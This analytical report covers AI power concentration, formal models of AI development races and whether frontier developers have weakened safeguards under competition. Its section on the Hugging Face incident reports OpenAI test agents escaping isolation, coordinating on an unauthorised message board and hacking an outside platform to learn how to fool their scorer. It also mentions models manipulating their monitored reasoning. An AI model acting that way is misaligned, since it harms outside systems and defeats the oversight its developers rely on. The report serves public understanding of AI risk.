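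China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan said in 2026 that it had trained a very large model entirely on Chinese chips. According to Fortune, the model performed about as well as ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had released in February. This suggests that a company can get within several months of the frontier without American hardware.

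### Cheaper AI and open weights

The strongest evidence that power over AI is spreading is its falling price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent, or 725 times less.

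The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it. They also warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work. Earlier estimates varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one in which prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only about threefold on another.

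Lower prices spread the use of AI more than they spread control over it. A customer who pays a fraction of a cent per question still depends on a company that can change the model or cut off access. While older abilities get cheaper, the best American models have been getting more expensive, according to The Decoder.

Open-weight models disperse control further, because a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. From January to May 2026, the best of them were about four months behind the best closed models on average, according to Epoch AI. The gap is larger in cyber offence and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October.

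A six-month-old model can still do a lot. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. So an official or executive with the newest AI would face opponents who also had useful AI, although criminals would have it too. How much older models would help those opponents depends on takeoff speed, since a six-month delay matters far more if AI research is automated.

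### What governments did in 2026

Governments can still restrain AI developers, including foreign ones. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals in 2026, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The case also shows how much power one government has, since the US could slow down a company that it does not govern and whose customers have no vote in American elections.

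Its dealings with American companies are harder to interpret. According to a summary by the news site Digg, The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement, the companies said they had told the government about the weaknesses first and had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

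The request was a check in that an outside body tried to limit work it considered dangerous. But it was reportedly only a request, and the companies could apparently decline at least part of it. The arrangement would also have left knowledge of how to break codes with a few researchers and an agency that both spies on communications and protects them, which is close to the exclusive access that could help a small group take power. The United States did brief at least one ally, Britain, whose cybersecurity agency then confirmed the discovery, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* in The Record. Oversight by Congress or a court would make such an arrangement safer, because neither works for the president.

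President Donald Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026 and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The task force could become a check on companies if it can inspect their models and order changes, but it would be a poor check on the White House because the president can dismiss its head.

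A government can also use its position as a customer to pressure a company. According to a March 2026 paper by Jared James Grogan, quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), the US government formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February. Such a label can shut a company out of government work. This account is second-hand, and the designation's significance depends on the reason for it. Excluding an unsafe supplier would protect the public, but punishing a supplier for limiting how officials may use its AI would weaken one of the few restraints on those officials.

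The chip rules support Amodei's view that governments are more dangerous than companies, because they affected a developer that had little say in them. The NSA's request is weaker evidence because the companies did not publicly agree to it.

### No seizure so far

No small group has yet used AI to seize a state, so the case for this danger rests on extrapolating from current trends. Ownership of computing power has become more concentrated since early 2024, but the American lead over China has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, and several companies remain close to the frontier. If these trends continued, a few firms would become very rich without any pulling far ahead. A takeover by a single company would probably require a break in these trends, such as fully automated research.

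The fact that no one has used AI to seize power is only weak evidence that existing checks are strong enough, because courts and governments have not yet had to stop anyone who did not need human soldiers and officials.

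## Why competition can make developers skip safety work

A close race could make every developer less careful. A developer whose nearest rival is three months behind may lose its lead if it spends four months on extra tests. If it skips the tests and the rival responds by skipping its own, the gap between them stays the same and both systems become more dangerous. Formal models of AI races show when this reasoning holds.

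### A race between two unequal teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published in *AI & Society* in 2016, describes the best-known of these models. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The outcome then depends only on the winner's *s*, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

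A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival succeeding safely. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. Capability and safety share a scale, so a lead of 0.2 equals the advantage a team gets by lowering its safety by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by going below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *d* to the runner-up, since that is the chance that its own AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will overtake if

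*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can raise its safety to *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, and still win. It would lose to a more reckless team if it were any more cautious, and being less cautious would add risk for no benefit. Its equilibrium safety is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. The runner-up then has an expected payoff of 0.2 if it lets the leader win and slightly less if it overtakes, so it stays behind. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake with a safety level just under 0.4. It would do so because its expected payoff would also be just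 under 0.4, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution.

The more capable team builds the AI in all these cases, so racing changes only how dangerous the AI is. A team without rivals would choose total safety, which in this model removes all risk, so the entire chance of disaster comes from racing. The model overstates the effect of racing if careful developers could also cause a disaster.

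### More teams, more enmity and more information

To calculate the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a number µ. When µ is high, ability mostly decides the race. When it is low, a team can gain a lot by skipping precautions. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, an arbitrary value, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

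| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity increases the danger whatever the teams know, unless they would take full precautions anyway. A higher µ reduces it.

Extra teams also make the race more dangerous if the teams know nobody's capability or everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. But this happens only when capability matters a great deal. At enmity 0.5, five teams are safer than two only if µ, which measures how much capability matters, is above about 3.8.

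The paper's most surprising result is that information can make the race more dangerous. The race is always at least as safe when teams know no one's capability, including their own, as when they know more. If teams do know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know each other's as well depends on the model's other parameters. A winner that knows every team's capability cuts corners if the runner-up is close behind, while a winner that knows only its own cuts corners if that capability is low. At enmity 1, sharing the information never makes the race safer. With two teams and enmity 0.5, sharing is safer when µ is below about 1.67. At µ = 1, for example, the risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own.

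### Luck and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A country whose score is ahead by *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mg*)), where *m* is the race's "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.2, the chance of winning is 55% if *m* is 1 and 88% if *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches *d*/*e*, its value in the 2013 model.

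Luck usually makes the race safer, because a country gains less by cutting corners if it might lose anyway. Luck also weakens the case for secrecy. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that luck has little effect on who wins. In one of their examples, with enmity between the countries at 0.9, private information becomes safer once *m*, the measure of decisiveness, reaches about 6.

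They suggest that races become more decisive as research matures. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists from several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and research became secret and hurried. Secrecy can also create a race by mistake. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States quickly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. These cases fit the model but hardly test it, since nobody measured how decisive the races were.

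*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. If the more capable company's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would ruin both companies becomes possible, and in the simplest case it becomes more likely as the gap widens. In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that can hide its progress until release can build a large lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break an understanding to go slowly.

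The two results about information differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to what they learn later. Real developers revise their plans every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems a better guide to most of the race. The 2013 warning is more relevant near the end of the race, when a team may have only one important decision left. Today's frontier companies know they have close rivals, but not exactly how close, because unreleased models are secret.

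### Does safety slow developers down?

In all these models, caution slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The assumption is clearly true of some precautions. A month of testing before release delays the release by a month, and chips that run safety experiments cannot train the next model at the same time.

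Other safety work makes a product better. Customers don't want a model that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so a company may gain business by fixing these faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts this argument for many kinds of accident and notes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on quality. But it also argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. Customers have little reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that has never happened and would mostly hurt other people. Competition could therefore make everyday AI more reliable without reducing the worst risks.

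Making AI safety easier to achieve does not necessarily solve the problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors of the trade-off between safety and performance. If a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance, companies can keep their old performance and gain the extra safety. Or, like cyclists who ride faster because they have helmets, they can build more powerful systems at the old level of risk. Competition pushes companies towards more performance, which can cancel the whole safety benefit.

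Safety breakthroughs still reduce risk if companies are already pushing performance as far as they can, because those companies have nothing left to gain by taking more risk. Small breakthroughs may therefore help more when developers are reckless than when they are moderately careful, while large ones help in both cases. Modeling Cooperation also found an extreme case in which a breakthrough raises total risk, but considers it highly unlikely in practice.

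According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), government subsidies for careful developers do not reliably improve safety when their competitors are almost as careful.

### Does the first to finish win?

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the premise that AI development is a race in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates became rich, but they did not give the United States lasting control of electricity, cars or computers, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, where a country two years behind just has slightly worse planes.

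He allows an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead almost immediately becomes insurmountable. But he thinks nobody could keep such a system aligned, since there would be no time to correct it between versions. He concludes that people who want to win the race at the expense of alignment are inconsistent, because losing hardly matters if AI is an ordinary technology, and alignment matters most if it isn't.

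If the loser can copy the winner's technology a year later, a rival's safe victory does it little harm. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to low enmity, and even a small lead then allows full precautions.

But Alexander leaves out the cases between AI as an ordinary technology and an overnight takeoff. For example, automated research could turn a lead of months into one of years without anyone losing control of the AI. He also asks whether winning the race matters to the world, but a company has a reason to hurry if it believes that winning matters to the company. Someone who wants to be the next Ford has that reason even if other countries will eventually build cars too.

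Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to be first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) lists three: a company with more users gets more data for improving its models, its best models can help build the next ones, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has adapted to their habits. In the paper's model, these advantages can lead two companies to release AI before they have finished testing it, even when both would earn more if they both waited.

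In the same model, competition can also make developers too slow. If two companies use similar technology, one can wait to see whether the other's system is safe. For a given advantage to being first, companies rush when the technology is probably safe. When the risk is higher, each may wait for the other to go first, and if the danger is high enough, neither releases early. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, which would not be true of an AI that had escaped control.

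### Would rivals be less careful?

A developer can justify cutting corners by saying that someone worse will otherwise win. The 2013 model partly supports this. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that in its two-team race, the runner-up's safety is (1 − *e*)*d*/*e*, where *d* is the leader's lead and *e* is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the runner-up's safety is 0.2, half the leader's level. But the runner-up is careless only because it is behind, and it would choose total safety if it had no rival. Both teams may sincerely believe that the other would be more dangerous, even though both would be safer without the pressure to hurry.

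Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about avoiding disaster than democracies do. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, so one reckless competitor can lead a more careful one to take more risks.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often if they were behind or if their opponent had been unsafe, which is some evidence that competition can lead people to skip safety work. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game and gives its payoffs. In each round, a safe player earned 1.0 against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe player earned 2.4 and 2.0 respectively. Each unsafe choice increased the player's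 own chance of losing everything at the end. A disaster hurt only the player who caused it, so the game left out an important part of the AI problem, the harm to others.

Competition might also make developers more careful, an idea called a "race to the top". A company with high standards could attract customers and staff, which would pressure others to match those standards. Rivals also have the skill and the motive to find faults in each other's models.

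*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to giving this formal support. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, if one company credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. Because each rival is then in less danger of losing, it can put more of its resources into safety.

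Other research suggests that the effect may be small. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. If one adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only part of the way to that pace, and under some ways of dividing the prize they might not slow down at all.

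A race to the top also requires that rivals and customers can see what a company does. They can test a model after its release, but not one that the company uses only internally. A promise to be careful will not change a rival's behaviour if the company can quietly drop it. The argument is therefore most convincing for faults that show up in products, and least convincing for a company's internal decisions about how fast to automate its own research.

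### Does everyone share the disaster?

Developers have a strong reason to avoid an AI catastrophe if it would kill them too. But a rival's AI could kill them just as easily, so stopping alone may not save them. Which of these considerations matters more depends on how the race is modeled.

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, argues that this description fits only if the risk of disaster is low. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, *W* the value of winning and *D* the harm from disaster. If the other side holds back, building the AI is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* and holding back is worth 0, so holding back is better if *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks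 disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

If the other side builds the AI anyway, holding back means certain defeat without removing the risk, so racing is still better. Above the threshold, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both sides race and one in which neither does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for rabbits if they don't trust each other. An agreement would then need ways for each side to check what the other is doing more than it would need punishments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize.

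*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and even if the disaster would be existential. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find something similar when the number of companies passes a critical level. Each company expects to suffer from a rival's disaster anyway, so it may as well try to win. The stag hunt also has an outcome in which both sides race at a loss, so the disagreement is over whether both sides could keep to an agreement on restraint or one would always break it.

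In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, the only stable strategy is pacing, in which companies deliberately hold back so that safety research can catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs could depend on what each company expects the other to do. Companies that underestimate the danger might therefore race when accurate beliefs would have led them to hold back.

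Gan separates two causes of racing, competition for the prize and the sharing of the danger among companies. When three companies compete, one that speeds up keeps all the benefit of arriving sooner but counts only about a third of the extra danger. In the main example, the three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power they spend on capability research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference and the shared danger for the rest, averaged over the two possible orders of removing these causes.

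The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At a starting risk of 25%, the prize accounts for 44% of the difference. Each company in the example spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research, so none drops a safety measure. The race is dangerous because it gives that research less time to produce results before AI becomes very powerful. If the companies kept racing, making each one spend 25% on safety would lower the risk only to about 54%. Rules that protect safety budgets may therefore fail to address much of the danger.

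### When regulating a race helps

A rule that slows everyone down also delays the benefits of AI, so it is not always worth having. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who copy whichever strategies earn the most. Unsafe developers work *s* times as fast as safe ones but risk losing everything with probability *p*. When the prize for finishing is large and close, the model has two important thresholds.

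If everyone is unsafe, developers reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The group is better off being safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer who races a safe one wins the whole prize, while two equally fast developers share it. This extra temptation keeps unsafe development popular until *p* reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*).

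If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the risk thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers in the model do better by taking the risk, and a rule against it would make them worse off. Between 33% and 78%, they choose to be unsafe although safety would be better for all of them, and Han and colleagues recommend regulation. Above 78%, they choose safety without regulation. If the prize is many years away, steady income along the way matters more than being first, and safe developers usually do better as long as unsafe ones face enough risk of an accident or of getting caught.

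These thresholds are too high to guide decisions about catastrophic risk, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn. A 33% chance of human extinction is far worse than a 33% chance that a company loses its investment. Counting the harm to everyone else would justify regulation at much lower levels of risk, although counting the public's gains from faster progress would raise the threshold again.

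## What developers have done under competitive pressure

Formal models can explain why a developer might skip safety work when a rival is close, but they can't show whether any company has done so. A case counts as corner-cutting only if the developer knew of a safeguard and dropped, shortened or weakened it because of a rival. This excludes cases where the developer never thought of the safeguard, or used it and it failed through bad luck or incompetence.

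Motive is the hardest part to establish from outside, because a mistake made in haste looks like any other mistake. The best evidence would be internal messages in which staff asked for more time and managers refused because a competitor was about to launch. Outsiders usually have only the company's own explanation, and blaming rivals is a convenient excuse for something the company wanted to do anyway. Timing is even weaker evidence, because frontier companies release models so often that almost any decision falls close to a launch.

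### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its written safety policy published in April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area such as cyberattacks. A model with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. But under a section on "marginal risk", OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has such a system without comparable safeguards.

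OpenAI attached three conditions to the change. It must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", sharing information to support that claim. The last condition is meant to avoid a "race to the bottom on safety", but it still ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of the most reckless developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

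The reasoning behind the clause works better for misuse than for loss of control. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can use whichever capable model has the weakest protection, so a second unprotected model may add little danger. But each misaligned system could cause a disaster by itself. If two systems each had a hypothetical, independent 10% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 19%, so a developer's model can add risk even when a rival's is already dangerous.

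The clause only gives permission, and OpenAI would not be cutting corners until it used that permission. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Anthropic went further by removing a promise to pause training. According to PC Gamer, its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this the policy's most significant update yet.

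Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy attributes this new approach to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

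This is the clearest case of all three conditions being met: Anthropic had a safeguard, removed it, and named rivals as the reason. But the safeguard was a promise about the future, and Anthropic dropped it before any pause was due. Anthropic also writes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed the rule because of what it expected rivals to do.

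The old rules may have been close to constraining Anthropic, though. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) recorded on 10 February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic rewrote the policy two weeks later. The timing doesn't prove that it did so to escape those requirements, but it makes it harder to treat the change as purely administrative.

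Anthropic replaced the pause pledge with commitments that depend on its competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that largely automates AI research or dramatically speeds it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are managing the risk well, it will match their standard, and delay if it has to. If a single competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay.

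Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply. Such uncertainty will be normal because so much of the frontier is hidden inside companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite defaults for handling it. OpenAI must keep its safeguards strict unless it can confirm that a rival is being reckless. Anthropic is free to continue unless it can confirm its own lead or its rivals' good behaviour, in which case it is bound to delay.

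Anthropic did add some checks. If an argument about rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how this affected the decision. It can still pause for any reason. thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that it finds reasonable itself.

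Some apparent loosening of safeguards has nothing to do with rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive safety assessments from three months to six. This halved the number of scheduled assessments, but Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequency ahead of quality. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem by building automated tests that could keep up with more frequent model updates, while continuing to use experts for deeper investigations. This change weakened a safeguard to suit OpenAI's release schedule if the automated tests miss problems that people would have caught, but improved it if they catch more.

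### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually publish a report, called a system card or model card, on the tests they ran before releasing a model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was not at the frontier.

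Google and OpenAI had both published safety reports for earlier models, so they knew about the safeguard. Google then delayed a report and OpenAI omitted one. Neither company cited competition as the reason, and a missing report doesn't show that anyone skipped the tests. The harm falls mainly on outsiders, who must decide without the report whether to trust a model already in use. A late report also removes one of the few ways competitors can check how careful their rivals are, and any race to the top depends on such checks.

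Some delays in publishing risk analyses are now part of the rules. Anthropic publishes a broad risk report every three to six months instead of with each model. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. That is a short deadline by regulatory standards, but a company using the model to build its next one could make a lot of progress in that time.

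### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had shared an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

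OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and instances of forbidden internet access. Staff traced a monitoring alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, so OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents found another way out the next day. OpenAI detected the wider problem on 19 July, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face. It accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

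It is unclear whether this was corner-cutting. OpenAI reports that the protections it uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it had deliberately switched off some protections to measure what the models could do without them. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use, which gives any company a reason to limit monitoring, especially a company in a race.

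There is no direct evidence that competition drove OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the agents' behaviour to cheating, persistence at impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and a tendency to adopt each other's goals. The response was slow because the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise the significance of what another team had seen in May. Wijk and colleagues cannot determine whether competition played a part, because their work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or the earlier incidents in training.

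Restarting the tests within two days of a serious breach looks hasty, but a company without competitors might also have done so once it believed it had fixed the fault. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, which makes an upcoming launch a less convincing explanation, although the tests also included GPT-5.6 Sol. Connecting the restart to the race would require evidence such as a deadline for these tests set with a competitor in mind.

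Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's models had internet access by accident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The three competitors could have made similar mistakes because the race was making them careless, or because they were all testing a new kind of agent whose abilities they had underestimated.

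### What insiders have described

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, before resigning publicly in September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but felt "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible.

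Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it might in the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to protect the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. His testimony is therefore good evidence of the pressure to race, and some evidence that Anthropic had not given in to it during the four months he was there.

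Two colleagues supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. His explanation does not include an example of a precaution that anyone skipped.

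Companies also face commercial pressure from investors, as well as from rivals. When Coxon resigned, both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic was reportedly aiming for a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Investors would want fast growth even from a company with no close competitor. Shortening tests to impress investors could be just as dangerous as shortening them to beat a rival, but slowing the company's rivals would do little to prevent it.

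The most senior warning came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he wrote on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading their written reasoning, and he reported that this was becoming less reliable, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. He called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd.

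Yet his essay also contains a racing argument. Pachocki explains that OpenAI focuses its research on AI that improves itself because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think greatly speeding up such research is the right choice for the field as a whole. He is describing, from inside the race, the same dilemma as the formal models. His strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other dangerous AI, but he writes that even this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

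Pachocki admitted that OpenAI can't safely continue at full speed, and an executive has little obvious reason to exaggerate such a problem at his own company. But he was predicting that safeguards would soon fall behind, and he did not admit that OpenAI had cut any. He also wanted binding standards, which would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if they applied to its competitors too.

### Pauses without an agreement

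OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down despite competition, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Before they did, Semafor reported in early 2026 that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more or less suggested that no company would slow down alone, at least without help from regulators.

OpenAI moved first, announcing in August 2026 a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for better evidence of alignment on a smaller scale. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that the company was making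 a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and was also responding to pressure from its own researchers.

OpenAI paused a second time from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It then resumed frontier training without live internet access.

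Anthropic followed on 30 November. According to Mynavi News, it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted to improve alignment and better protect its models' weights, and it is prepared to wait longer if that work isn't finished. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

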